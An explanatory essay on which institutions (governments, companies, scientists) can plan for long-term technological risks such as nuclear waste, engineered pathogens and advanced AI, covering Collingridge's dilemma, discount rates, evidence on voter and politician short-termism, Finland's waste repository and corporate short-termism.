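# Who should plan for long-term technological risk: scientists, governments, companies, or several together

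## What planning for long-term technological risk requires

Long-term technological risk is the chance that a technology will do serious harm decades or more after people start using it, or harm that nobody can undo. Governments, companies and scientists all make decisions that raise or lower this risk, and people have argued about how society can control it since at least the 1970s. The stakes are highest with transformative technologies, meaning those able to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the most commonly cited candidate.

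Nuclear waste is the oldest of the standard examples. Some of it stays dangerous for many thousands of years, longer than any state or company has lasted. In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), the legal scholar Edward Parson rates the safety record of working reactors very highly, but he counts the disposal of high-level waste among the industry's most serious unresolved risks. Engineered pathogens are viruses or bacteria that people have altered, for instance to spread more easily between humans. The risks of advanced AI are harder to define because they depend so much on how people use it. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) include among its possible effects a global catastrophe, human extinction, and the "lock-in" of some feature of the world for an extremely long time, such as a totalitarian regime that AI helps keep in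 power. They also write that AI could speed up progress in biotechnology, which could let people with little expertise make dangerous pathogens.

Delayed harm and irreversible harm are different problems. Buried waste may take decades to cause harm, but many mistakes with it can be corrected. If a store starts to leak in fifty years, engineers can probably dig up the contents and repack them, provided that somebody is still monitoring the site and can pay for the work. An engineered virus might kill within weeks of its release, and nobody could recall the virus or any published instructions for making it. AI could plausibly cause either delayed or irreversible harm.

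Planning for delayed harm requires patience. When harm is irreversible, societies can't rely on trial and error, which is how they have usually dealt with technological risk. Parson gives the example of cars. People put millions of dirty cars on the road and only later began to clean them up. He considers that approach a success only where nature can absorb the damage without collapsing suddenly or permanently.

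### Five requirements

The obvious candidates to plan for long-term technological risk are governments, the companies that build and sell the technology, and the scientists who often understand it first. They could also share the work. An arrangement that gives each of them a recognised role in making the rules is called multi-stakeholder governance. Whoever does the planning needs five things.

- *Foresight* is enough knowledge of what a technology might do, and by what route, to choose a sensible response in advance.
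- *Incentive* is a reason to act on that knowledge. It depends heavily on the actor's time horizon, which is how far ahead the consequences lie that the actor takes into account when it decides.
- *Power to act* covers money, staff, technical access and legal authority.
- *Commitment over time* is the ability to keep to a plan for as long as the danger lasts, through changes of leadership and of public mood.
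- *Legitimacy* is the right to make decisions that bind other people, as distinct from the skill to make them well.

An actor can easily meet one of these requirements and lack another. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) draws on interviews with 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, companies and campaign groups. One was a senior epidemiologist who had advised governments. In late 2019, just before Covid-19 spread, the epidemiologist feared that the world would take pandemic preparation seriously only after a disaster, much as the United States had rethought its security only after September 2001. They also explained that public health agencies struggle to secure steady funding from year to year. In this case there was foresight and an agency with the right remit, but no commitment.

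Another interviewee, who tries to influence legislators, persuaded a senior aide to a member of the US Congress that certain catastrophic risks deserved attention. Together they changed a few words in a directive, and a significant amount of money went to research on those risks. By this account, the member neither understood the issue nor cared about it. The foresight and motive came from the unelected interviewee, who relied on the member's power and legitimacy. The director of a non-governmental organisation described a different gap, in which a laboratory or country that adopts safeguards on its own may simply drive the work to places without them. Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees through personal contacts and onward referrals, so these accounts are evidence that such gaps occur, but little evidence of how common they are.

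### Collingridge's dilemma

Regulators tend to have the most power over a technology before they know what its effects will be. The British historian of science David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, in *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, regulators could easily change its course, but they do not know which course to prefer, because the effects appear only when people use it widely and arrange their lives around it. By the time the harm is plain, regulators can no longer easily change course, because firms have built factories, workers have jobs and customers have habits that give them all reasons to resist.

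Clarke and Whittlestone add reasons why governments in particular fall behind. Developers know more about a new technology than the officials who regulate it, technology companies can outbid governments for skilled staff, and interest groups lobby to protect arrangements that benefit them. Uncertainty also helps people who want to continue a risky activity. Parson cites work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how large a catch a fish stock can sustain. Political pressure pushes the estimate towards the optimistic end, and people overfish despite laws against it.

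Taken literally, the dilemma implies that technology cannot be controlled, which Parson thinks history refutes. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. Chemists already understand what comes out of a new engine's exhaust, for example, and regulators can limit it without understanding much else about the engine. The risks of civil aviation and nuclear power are less well understood, because the worst accidents are rare and have tangled causes. But control is unusually good, because a limited number of competent organisations run the systems, engineers can add several layers of protection, and almost nobody opposes strict safety in principle. Funders and regulators also have strong control over risky scientific research, because much of it depends on public money and takes place in small, closely connected communities. Parson cautions that when experts judged the chance of catastrophe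 to be remote, let the research go ahead and nothing happened, they may have judged well or been lucky.

The dilemma is most severe in other conditions. One is the discovery of a new mechanism of harm, as when chemists found in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons, which industry already used on a large scale, destroy the ozone layer. Another is harm that depends mostly on how people choose to use a general capability. A third is a technology so loosely defined that its name covers very different activities, and Parson counts AI among these technologies. AI also fits his description of a general capability, so experience with car exhausts and airliners is probably a poor guide to it.

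For the hard cases, Parson proposes that risk assessors consider disciplined speculation, including about how people might want to use a new capability, instead of waiting for evidence that would satisfy a scientific journal. He wants regulators to step in earlier, at the research stage if necessary, and accept that they will sometimes control too much. They should be able to tighten or loosen the rules as they learn. He would also give technically competent bodies more authority, including some say over what falls within the rules.

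These are reasonable ways round the dilemma, but each has a drawback. Parson admits that his proposals move authority from democratic bodies to technocratic ones, in which experts hold political authority because of their expertise. The proposals gain foresight and power but lose some legitimacy. Adjustable rules also make commitment harder, because if one regulator can loosen a control in response to evidence, the next can loosen it under pressure from lobbyists.

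### Costs that fall on later people

Someone who foresees the danger and can act in time still needs a reason to do so. Much technological risk is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. According to Parson, the benefits of an innovation are usually concrete, come soon and go to identifiable people, while the harms are diffuse, come late and fall on everybody.

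Farmers downstream of a factory that pollutes a river can sue, bargain or vote. People who are not yet born can do none of these things, which makes an externality across time worse than the ordinary kind. Nathan and Hyams describe proposals to tax or limit dangerous research so that those who do it bear some of its cost. That could work reasonably well for harm that occurs while the responsible firm still exists, but it works badly for harm in a hundred years, when the firm may have dissolved. After human extinction, nobody would be left to claim compensation or pay it.

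A decision-maker who cares about future generations still has to compare spending today with harm in the distant future. Economists do this by discounting, which means reducing the value of a future cost or benefit by a yearly percentage called the discount rate. At a rate *r*, a cost or benefit *B* that occurs in *t* years is worth *B* / (1 + *r*)^*t* today.

At a discount rate of 3% a year, $1 billion of damage in 100 years, after allowing for inflation, counts as about $52 million today, which is $1 billion divided by 1.03 to the power of 100, or about 19.2. At 7%, the divisor is about 868 and the damage counts as about $1.15 million. An official who uses 7% should therefore refuse to spend even $2 million now to prevent the damage for certain, while one who uses 3% should be willing to spend $50 million.

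HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance issued to British officials that February, gave three reasons for discounting future benefits, which together made up a rate of 3.5%. Half a percentage point reflected people's preference for having a benefit sooner. Two points reflected the expectation that people will be richer later, so an extra pound will matter less to them. The remaining point allowed for catastrophic risk. The rate fell to 3% after 30 years and 2.5% after 75 because these quantities are uncertain so far ahead. In November 2026, after an independent review by the economists Freeman and Groom (*Green Book Discount Rate Review*, 2026), the government cut the headline rate to 3% (University of York, 2026).

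Short-termism means giving up a larger later benefit for a smaller earlier one because of pressure on the decision-maker. Discounting doesn't require such pressure, since an official can openly apply the same rate to every project with no election or shareholder in mind. But the half-point of the rate that reflects impatience is hard to defend when one generation gains by imposing a lasting loss on another. HM Treasury accepted that objection, which it took from the Stern Review of the economics of climate change, and told officials to repeat their longest-term calculations without the half-point. Freeman and Groom would instead have officials publish the undiscounted costs and benefits year by year, so that people can argue about fairness separately. They also doubt that any standard rate suits nuclear decommissioning. For irreversible outcomes they prefer "real options" methods, which put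 a value on keeping a choice open until more is known.

### The Paradox of Doom

Under the British allowance for catastrophe, a higher chance of disaster raises the discount rate, so future benefits count for less, including the benefits of preventing disasters. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) turns this into a general model. Let *m* be a person's own chance of dying in a given year and *M* the chance that humanity dies out in that year. Someone who cares only about their own life gives next year a weight of (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*) relative to this year, because either risk could end their life. For someone who cares equally about their descendants, births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction, so in a population of constant size *m* drops out and the weight is 1 − *M*.

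If people believe that the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, a benefit 100 years away keeps about 90% of its weight in their decisions. If they believe the risk is 1% a year, it keeps about 37%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who recognise a greater danger grow more impatient, which weakens their incentive to invest in removing it. They offer this as one reason societies spend too little on preventing climate change, pandemics and disasters from AI.

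The result assumes that the annual risk, *M*, stays constant forever and that nothing people do can change it, whereas the purpose of prevention is to change it. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge an exception, in which people who believe that a measure will work can approve it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time. In the model, if population and consumption are constant, the future is worth 1/*M* years of consumption. Permanently halving a risk of 1% a year raises that value from 100 years to 200, which is a very large return, while halving a risk of 10% raises it only from 10 years to 20. The paradox is therefore a good deal weaker than the title suggests when prevention works, though it remains because the gain still shrinks as the starting risk rises. It is also weaker for a danger confined to a few decades, because the reduction in the weight of later years stops compounding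 once the danger has passed. The result is theoretical, and Growiec and Prettner did not test whether people who come to fear extinction actually become less patient.

Freeman and Groom argue the opposite way for disasters that leave survivors. The benefits of pandemic preparation arrive when society is in trouble and help is worth most, so they recommend a lower starting discount rate for it, 1.5% against 3% for ordinary projects. Both rates then decline over time. Under the full schedules, a benefit of $1 billion in 100 years is worth roughly $340 million today for the protective project and $78 million for the ordinary one. This does not contradict Growiec and Prettner, because extinction leaves nobody to benefit from the help.

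### The commitment problem

Even a good plan has to last. A commitment problem arises when people can't easily bind their later selves or their successors to a plan made now. Precautions against distant harm are highly vulnerable to this problem because the burdens come first and the benefits last, and each new set of leaders can decide to stop bearing those burdens. If a precaution must survive 25 successive four-year governments, and each has a 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that it lasts the full century is about 28%.

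The US government has changed its rules about discounting and then reversed the change. In 2003, the Office of Management and Budget issued Circular A-4, which required federal agencies to discount future costs and benefits at both 3% and 7% a year. A new version in November 2023 dropped the 7% rate and lowered the other to 2%, at which $1 billion of damage a century from now would count as about $138 million today. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version began to apply to most final regulations in January 2025. The Office rescinded it that February and restored the 2003 version.

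A reversal of this kind is not always harmful. Collingridge's dilemma means that early plans are based on little knowledge, and a plan that nobody could revise would preserve early mistakes. The British government has promised to review its discount rate every five years, so the rate can be corrected on a known schedule. The 2023 US circular also called for an update every three years, but the next administration scrapped it before the first update was due.

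## Whether governments can look past the next election

Elected governments can tax, license and ban, and they have more legitimacy than companies or scientists. The usual doubts are about their incentives and commitment. *Governing for the Future* (Boston, 2014) describes the common worry that elected governments gain most from policies that pay off before the next vote, and so give long-term risks too little weight. Some politicians share this worry. Yoshihiko Noda, then prime minister of Japan, told the United Nations in 2012 that parliamentary democracy represents people living now and guarantees nothing to future generations.

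The argument that democracies are short-sighted has three premises:

1. Voters discount the future, so a benefit in twenty years wins fewer votes than an equal benefit now.
2. Politicians want to win the next election, so they give voters what they want.
3. Elections come every few years, so politicians have little reason to pay for anything whose benefits arrive later than that.

If all this is true, a government will reject a precaution that costs money now and brings benefits only decades later, even when the benefits are many times the cost. But the argument depends on every premise. If voters cared about the distant future, politicians who followed their wishes would have to care about it too, and frequent elections would help hold them to it. And voters' impatience would do little damage if politicians felt free to ignore it.

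Other explanations don't depend on impatient voters. MacKenzie (2013), in *Future Publics*, lists two: powerful groups have short-term interests to protect, and people who do not yet exist have no political power. MacKenzie later added the commitment problem, in which governments hesitate to invest because their successors may cancel the investment. Ogami (2024), in *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism*, a review of 57 studies, finds this last explanation plausible but notes that MacKenzie offered no substantive evidence for it.

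### Jacobs's theory of policy investment

Democracies sometimes accept costs now for benefits that come much later. The political scientist Alan Jacobs, in *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), calls such decisions "policy investments" and tries to explain when governments make them by comparing the history of pensions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. Pensions suit the question because a government can either raise contributions early and build up a fund, or pay today's pensioners from today's contributions and leave the shortfall for later.

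Jacobs argues that a policy investment must overcome three obstacles. The first is electoral risk. Voters give policy limited attention and notice an immediate cost more easily than a distant gain, so a government that feels safe in office can make investments that an insecure one can't. The second is prediction. Long-term effects are complicated, and political leaders must broadly agree that the policy will work and that later politicians won't be able to misuse it. The third concerns what Jacobs calls institutional capacity, which mostly has to do with organised interest groups. A group facing a cost would rather shift it to someone else than bear it for a later gain. In the pension cases, as Ogami summarises them, groups accepted costly reforms when their own members would gain in the long run and rival groups were strong enough to resist taking on the costs.

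The theory explains why the same country can plan well in one field and badly in another, but its evidence comes from four rich countries and one kind of policy, pensions, which are an easy case. Most of the people who will retire in the next forty years are already alive, so officials can count them, and many of the workers who pay higher contributions will collect the pension themselves. Nobody can make a similar forecast for engineered pathogens, and people who pay to contain nuclear waste will die long before most of the benefit arrives. Prediction is probably the hardest of the three hurdles for technological risk.

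### What voters reward

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) provides the best-known evidence that voters are short-sighted. Healy and Malhotra compared US disaster spending with election returns and found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness. They also estimated that $1 of preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage, so a government that spends only on what wins votes wastes a great deal of money.

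Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, found something similar among French mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. A natural disaster lowered a mayor's chance of winning. Prevention plans softened the effect of disasters on the town's budget, but voters did not reward mayors for them. Voters did reward mayors for investment spending and for cutting debt. One reason may be that voters can see a new school or road more easily than a prevention plan. Indifference to the future would not easily explain the difference, because much of the benefit of investment and debt reduction also comes later.

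These studies infer what voters want from how they voted. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, asked people directly, surveying 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent. In the 2021 survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Clear majorities favoured prevention even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government. Prevention also kept its lead after respondents read a list of reasons to favour relief.

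Gilens and colleagues then described a governor running for re-election who either had or had not raised spending on prevention or relief. They told respondents that any increase had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Extra spending on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as extra spending on relief. The share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

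Because people can sound prudent in a survey without consequence, Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. State legislatures had put 11 of these to voters at general elections. Voters approved 82% of the 11, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put to voters at general elections in a similar period. Only one of the 12, a 2006 flood-prevention measure in California, had a statewide opinion poll beforehand. In that poll, 59.6% of people with an opinion supported the measure, and 64.3% of voters later voted for it.

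The evidence from ballot measures is fairly weak. Nine of the 11 measures passed, and one more defeat would have brought the pass rate below the general average. Legislatures also choose when to hold such votes, sometimes just after a disaster. Still, these voters agreed to spend money, in some cases billions of dollars.

Both sets of findings could be true, because voters can approve of prevention without noticing when they get it. Journalists cover relief because it follows a disaster that is already in the news. Few people learn how much their state spent on flood defences in a quiet year, but every respondent in the survey experiment knew what the governor had done. Gilens and colleagues think this explanation is likely. They also cite Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Legislators who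 believe this have little reason to advertise prevention, so voters hear even less about it.

How short-sighted people are may also depend on whether they are looking backwards or forwards. Ogami reviews an American experiment in which Prior and colleagues (2023) asked people to evaluate national conditions in both the past and the future. People discounted future benefits only modestly, and they gave more weight to future outcomes than to past ones at the same distance from the present. They also preferred to take losses, such as job losses, immediately rather than later. People seem to be most short-sighted when judging the past, and elections are partly a verdict on what a government has already done. Healy and Malhotra measured that kind of verdict, while most of the questions in the later surveys were about what governments should do next.

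Floods and epidemics are familiar dangers, and most respondents could expect to benefit from preparations for them. The evidence is less encouraging for benefits that are further away. Ogami describes a Finnish experiment in which people accepted policies that would bring benefits in 5 to 10 years, but support dropped significantly when the benefits were 20 to 30 years away. Surveys about future generations have produced conflicting results. Most people in a British survey gave future generations at least as much weight as their own, while most in a German survey wanted their government to put present needs first.

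Doubt may be a bigger obstacle than impatience. In an American experiment on pension reform, Jacobs and Scott Matthews found that delay put people off less than doubts about whether a complex policy would work and whether they could trust the government to carry it out. Precautions against new technologies are likely to raise the same doubts, because they are usually complex and uncertain. But a government can do more about distrust than about impatience. In later work, the same researchers found that people were more willing to pay a tax for infrastructure when the rules made it hard for politicians to divert the money.

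### What politicians choose

Many accounts of democratic short-termism assume that politicians look no further than the next election. In *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) tested this assumption on more than 1,500 elected local politicians in Canada between 2020 and 2022. They asked each politician to imagine a council vote on a major bridge in very poor repair. The council could patch the bridge within a few months, before the next election, and keep it in use for another 10 years. Or it could build a new bridge that would last at least 60 years, but construction would take five years, disrupt traffic throughout and finish after the election.

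In every year of the survey, a majority of politicians chose the new bridge over the repairs. Those close to an election were no more likely than others to choose the repairs, and individual politicians did not become more short-sighted as their election approached.

Politicians' beliefs about voters made a much bigger difference. When Sheffer and colleagues asked whether voters focus on the short term or the long term, 48% of politicians leaned towards the short term, 35% towards the long term, and 17% chose the midpoint. Politicians who thought voters were short-sighted were 16 percentage points less likely to choose the new bridge than those who thought the opposite.

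After the first survey, Sheffer and colleagues rewrote the question to emphasise traffic jams and angry residents. Support for the new bridge fell by about 12 points, and the fall was clearest among politicians who thought voters were short-sighted. The new wording also cut the repair time from four months to ten weeks, which may explain some of the fall.

These results suggest that politicians respond to voters, or at least to what they think voters want. If they underestimate how patient voters are, as the American state legislators apparently did, then some short-sighted policy results from a mistake that better information could correct. The survey can't prove this, because a politician who prefers quick repairs for some other reason might still blame the voters.

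The choice was also hypothetical. No politician could lose a seat over the bridge or had to find the money for it, and people may answer more responsibly on a questionnaire than they would in a council chamber. Sheffer and colleagues point out that local politicians in Canada usually win re-election, so they may have little to fear from voters. The study measured the time to an election in years, so it might have missed changes in politicians' preferences in the last few weeks. A bridge is also a fairly easy test of foresight, since the politicians who approve it will probably live long enough to use it.

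Cronert and Nyman (2023), in *Do voters' biases impede future-oriented policy-making?*, asked local politicians in Sweden how many circumstances on a list would make them less likely to support a proposed cycle path. They didn't ask which ones, so that the politicians could answer more candidly. A randomly chosen group saw one extra item, that work would not begin until after the next election. Among politicians from governing parties, the average answer was 0.175 higher in this group, which implies that the delay would put off about 17% of them. The effect was more than three times as large among politicians whose parties had an even chance of staying in power as among those whose parties were almost certain to stay.

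Elections shortened the time horizons of only a minority of politicians in this case. The wider evidence is also mixed. According to Ogami, governments in a study of 125 countries produced fewer environmental laws in the year before an election, while members of the US House of Representatives were more likely to vote for environmental policies at that time.

The Swedish results also conflict with Jacobs's claim that safe governments invest more. In earlier work, Cronert and Nyman found that Swedish municipalities invested more when the governing parties might lose. Studies across rich democracies, however, have found higher petrol taxes where electoral competition is weaker. This may be because voters notice a cycle path as soon as the digging starts, so building one can help a worried government, whereas they see the cost of a petrol tax but not its benefit. Voters would also struggle to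 see the benefit of successful precautions against a technological disaster, because the disaster would not happen.

Cronert and Nyman also asked what matters when a council decides on a major investment. Governing politicians gave the highest ratings to broad support on the council and the likelihood that a new government would leave the decision alone, ahead of visible gains before the next election. This partly supports MacKenzie's suggestion that fear of reversal discourages investment. It also fits the research on power-sharing that Ogami reviews. Parties seem more willing to pay for long-term projects when they expect to govern in coalitions or keep some influence in opposition, presumably because they can protect those projects later.

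### Whether autocracies plan further ahead

There is little direct evidence on whether countries without competitive elections plan further ahead, as they should if elections were the main cause of short-sighted policy. Fankhauser and colleagues (2015), whose work Ogami describes, counted climate laws and found that democracies passed significantly fewer of them in election years, so elections do seem to have held back legislation. Even so, democracies passed more climate laws on average than other countries did.

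This is only weak evidence in favour of democracy. A count of laws doesn't measure how strict they are or whether anybody enforces them, and democracies differ from autocracies in many other ways, including wealth. But the evidence doesn't support the idea that autocracies are more far-sighted. In slides for another talk in 2014, Boston judged that democracies are on balance biased towards the present, but saw no suggestion that dictatorships are better.

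Autocracies probably vary a lot in how far ahead they plan. A ruler who expects to govern for thirty years and then hand power to a chosen heir has some reason to plan ahead, while one who fears a coup next month has a shorter horizon than any elected minister. An autocrat can impose an expensive precaution over industry's objections, but he can drop it just as easily because no independent court or opposition party can hold him to it. Officials who fear him may also hide bad news, making dangers harder to foresee. Any gain in power to act would therefore come with weaker commitment, a loss of legitimacy, and probably worse foresight.

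### Official bodies for future generations

Some democracies have tried to counter short-term thinking by giving an official body the job of considering future people. Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. The committee's 17 members, all members of parliament, study long-term issues, including new technologies, and respond to a report on the future that the government submits once each parliamentary term. They do not normally handle bills and have no veto. The committee probably improves what politicians know about the future, but it is hard to trace particular laws to its work. It had no part in Finland's schedule for burying nuclear waste, which was set in 1983, ten years before the committee existed.

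In 2001 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations, led by a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. Shoham could demand information from government bodies and give an opinion on bills. He was also entitled to enough time to prepare that opinion, so he could delay legislation. The Knesset did not replace him when his term ended in 2006, and the commission could not prevent the Knesset from abolishing the post in 2010.

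The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to take account of the long-term effects of their actions. It also created a commissioner who can review their decisions and make recommendations. Public bodies must respond, but they can reject a recommendation if they give reasons. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a plan for a new stretch of the M4 motorway near Newport. In 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road, even though a planning inspector had recommended it. He cited cost and environmental damage, so it is difficult to say how much Howe's opposition contributed.

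Three cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that politicians can ignore a body that only gives advice and have a motive to abolish one that can obstruct them. Each of these bodies depends on the parliament whose short-sightedness it is supposed to correct. A legislature could make such a body harder to abolish, or let it overrule ministers, but this would raise the same questions of legitimacy as any independent expert agency.

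### Finland's nuclear waste repository

Finland has kept to one plan for its nuclear waste through more than forty years of elections, and that plan grew out of a five-year deadline. Officials gave the power company TVO's first plant an operating licence for only five years because TVO had no adequate long-term plan for its spent fuel, according to *Safely in the ancient bedrock* (2023), published by the industry's trade association, Finnish Energy. TVO needed a solution before the licence expired if it wanted to keep its reactors running. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes the short licence as an important reason why TVO began to look for alternatives, including burial.

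In 1983 the Finnish government set a schedule for companies to find a nuclear waste site by the end of 2000, begin construction in 2010 and start burying waste in 2020. According to a summary by PNNL, a US national laboratory, the process gave the host municipality a veto. Investigators examined four sites in detail and found all four suitable, so the final choice depended on local acceptance and economics. The government approved a site at Olkiluoto, on the west coast, in December 2000, the last month that the schedule allowed. Its *Finland decision in principle* refers to the 1983 target.

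The money is also fairly well protected. *Nuclear Waste Management Fund* (Väätäinen, 2018), a presentation by an official at the responsible ministry, explains that holders of nuclear operating licences must pay all the costs of managing their waste. They pay for the remaining work in advance, into a fund that held €2.6 billion at the time. The ministry oversees the fund but keeps it outside the state budget, which makes it harder for a government to spend the money on something more popular.

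These arrangements deal with each of Jacobs's hurdles. Power companies bear the cost, so voters see no new tax. Engineers can estimate how much waste there will be and how it will behave. The companies can't easily pass the cost to anyone else, and they get permission to operate in return. Local consent removed another source of opposition. In the United States, Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate for a national repository in 1987 without local consent, and overrode the state's formal objection in 2002. Nevada's politicians kept fighting, and the project lost its funding about a decade later.

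Finland's method would be hard to copy for many other technologies. It worked on a few large companies that needed a licence, and everybody knew what the waste was and who had produced it. Officials can't tell which plan to demand where Collingridge's dilemma is severe. They also have no licence to withhold if a small laboratory can do the dangerous work without permission.

The repository has not yet received any spent fuel. Posiva, the company that TVO and another power company, Fortum, set up to build and run it, applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021. The ministry asked the nuclear regulator for an opinion by the end of 2023, then extended the deadline in stages to June 2026. The regulator found in August 2026 that the facility met the safety requirements, and the government granted the licence that October. This was 22 years after construction began on the site, according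 to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). No other country has granted an operating licence for a spent fuel repository.

Posiva still has to complete its tests and pass a final inspection, and it has given no date for the first burial, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). The project is therefore at least six years behind the 1983 schedule. That is a modest delay for a target set 37 years in advance, and much of it occurred because the regulator took longer than planned to check the safety case.

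Posiva plans to bury about 3,300 canisters of spent fuel, at most 60 a year, finishing in the 2120s. It must give the regulator an updated case for long-term safety within ten years, which leaves room to correct mistakes. The plan requires future governments to cooperate for only another century, because after that the rock and the sealed canisters should contain the waste without further maintenance. Once Posiva has filled in and closed the tunnels, responsibility for the fuel will pass to the Finnish state.

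## Whether companies look further ahead than politicians

A business owner can sell the company for a price that reflects its expected future profits, but a politician who leaves office can't sell the future benefits of a good policy. Some defenders of markets conclude that companies look further ahead than governments do, and that governments are the wrong institution to rely on for protecting the distant future.

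The argument depends on how buyers price an asset, such as a farm or a share in a company. They estimate the income it will produce in each future year, discount those amounts, and pay no more than their total. Even an owner about to sell therefore gains by keeping the asset in good condition.

Suppose a farmer will retire after one more harvest. The land earns $100,000 a year, and buyers who want a 5% return will pay $2 million for it. Overworking the soil would earn the farmer an extra $50,000 this season, but it would shrink every later harvest by a tenth and lower the land's sale price to $1.8 million. The farmer would end up $150,000 worse off, so even one who cares nothing about the next owner has a reason to protect the soil. An elected official managing the same farm in a final term would not receive the sale price, and might do better by overworking the land and giving the extra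 food to supporters. Government debt is a common example of the same temptation, because it lets politicians spend now and leave later taxpayers to repay the money.

One reply is that this comparison wrongly assumes politicians follow only their own interests. If they did, elections would be pointless, because whoever won would serve the highest bidder. Democracy works to the extent that voters choose people who share their concerns, and the surveys on disaster prevention suggest that those concerns can reach well past the end of a term. Another reply is that nobody owns the climate. No person or company bears a significant share of the damage from climate change, so none gains much by preventing it, while politicians have at least some incentive to try. Defenders of markets can accept that companies' incentives are badly wrong in such cases and still doubt that governments would improve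 them.

### What an asset's price leaves out

An owner's care raises the sale price only if buyers can see its effects. Someone buying a farm can test the soil, but someone buying shares in a company that develops engineered microbes or advanced AI can't check for dangers that the company's own scientists don't yet understand. Where Collingridge's dilemma is severe, the share price may not fall until the harm is hard to prevent.

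Even well-informed buyers care only about the income and costs that come with the asset. If a farmer exhausts the soil, the next owner pays less for the land, so the farmer bears the loss and there is no externality. But if the farm's pesticides will seep into a village's wells in twenty years, the villagers bear the harm, and the farm's price won't drop unless buyers expect a court or regulator to make the owner pay.

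Most long-term technological risks threaten other people more than the company that creates them. A power company has good reason to look after a reactor that it hopes to run or sell for another forty years. It has much less reason to worry about where the waste will be in a thousand years, unless the law makes it pay for disposal in advance, as Finland's does.

Investors also give income in the distant future little weight, even when they will collect all of it. The 7% discount rate in the US government's Circular A-4 is an estimate of what private capital earns before tax. An investor who wants that return gives distant income far less weight than an official who uses the circular's lower rate of 3%. So investors may look further ahead than a politician who thinks only about the next election, but a government that follows its own discounting guidance can look further still.

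### Limited liability and catastrophic harm

Courts can correct some of this. If a company expects to pay for the harm it causes, its owners have a reason to prevent it. But a company can't pay more than it has, and limited liability means its shareholders can lose only what they invested.

Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets is considering a project that would earn it $2 billion but has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose only its $50 billion, so its expected liability is $0.5 billion. On average, the company gains $1.5 billion from going ahead, while society, including the company, loses $8 billion.

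The project would be worthwhile for the company if the chance of disaster were below about 4%, but for society only if it were below 0.2%. The company would also reject $1 billion of safety work that could halve the chance of disaster, because the work would save it only $250 million in expected damage, even though it would save society $5 billion.

The company can reduce its liability further by running the project through a subsidiary. If the subsidiary has assets of $1 billion and the courts treat it as separate from the company, the expected liability falls to $10 million. Delay also reduces the liability's present value: at a discount rate of 7%, an expected liability of $0.5 billion due in 50 years is equivalent to about $17 million today.

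Lawyers call a person or firm "judgment proof" if it is too poor to pay what a court awards against it. The legal economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that such a firm takes too little care and engages in dangerous activities too readily, because it has no reason to count the harm it could never pay for. One remedy is to make firms buy liability insurance, since an insurer has reason to charge more for dangerous practices or refuse to cover them. That could work for a small chemical plant that might do $100 million of damage, but not for a $1 trillion disaster, which no single insurer could pay for either.

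Real companies may be more cautious than this arithmetic implies. Managers lose their jobs and reputations when a company collapses, and they can't spread that risk across many employers as an investor spreads money across many shares. Large investment funds own part of almost every big company, so a disaster that one company causes would reduce the value of their other holdings. In principle, these funds should therefore press every company they invest in to avoid such risks.

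### Whether managers serve the owners' long-term interests

The asset-price argument is about owners, but in most large companies salaried managers make the decisions. Publicly traded US companies report their profits every quarter, and financial analysts forecast them. In a survey that Graham and colleagues published in 2005, almost half of executives said they would rather turn down a worthwhile investment than miss the analysts' forecast.

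Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, looked for signs of short-term thinking in the accounts of about 1,500 US companies between 1990 and 2018. Research and development (R&D) spending is a useful measure because accounting rules make companies subtract it from profits immediately, while any benefit may take years to arrive. Terry compared companies whose annual profits just met the forecast with those that just missed it. R&D spending grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly at the companies that just met it, and they had fewer new patents over the next four years than expected from their earlier record.

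Spending on buildings and equipment showed no clear difference, as one would expect if some managers trim research to reach a target, because companies subtract that spending from profits only gradually. Managers also have personal reasons to reach the target. Chief executives and finance chiefs at companies that just met the forecast earned 3.6% more than those at companies that just missed it, and were less likely to leave within a year. The comparison does not prove that the pressure caused the cuts because, as Terry points out, companies with strong prospects can more easily trim research, so they may be unusually common among those that just meet forecasts.

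To estimate the wider effects, Terry built a model of the whole economy and fitted it to these data. In the model, short-term pressure lowers economic growth by 0.05 percentage points a year and social welfare by about 1%, but raises the value of companies by about 1%. Managers in the model enjoy running large research programmes and, without profit targets, would spend more on them than is good for the owners. But other companies learn from that research and customers benefit from it, so cutting it harms society more than it helps the owners.

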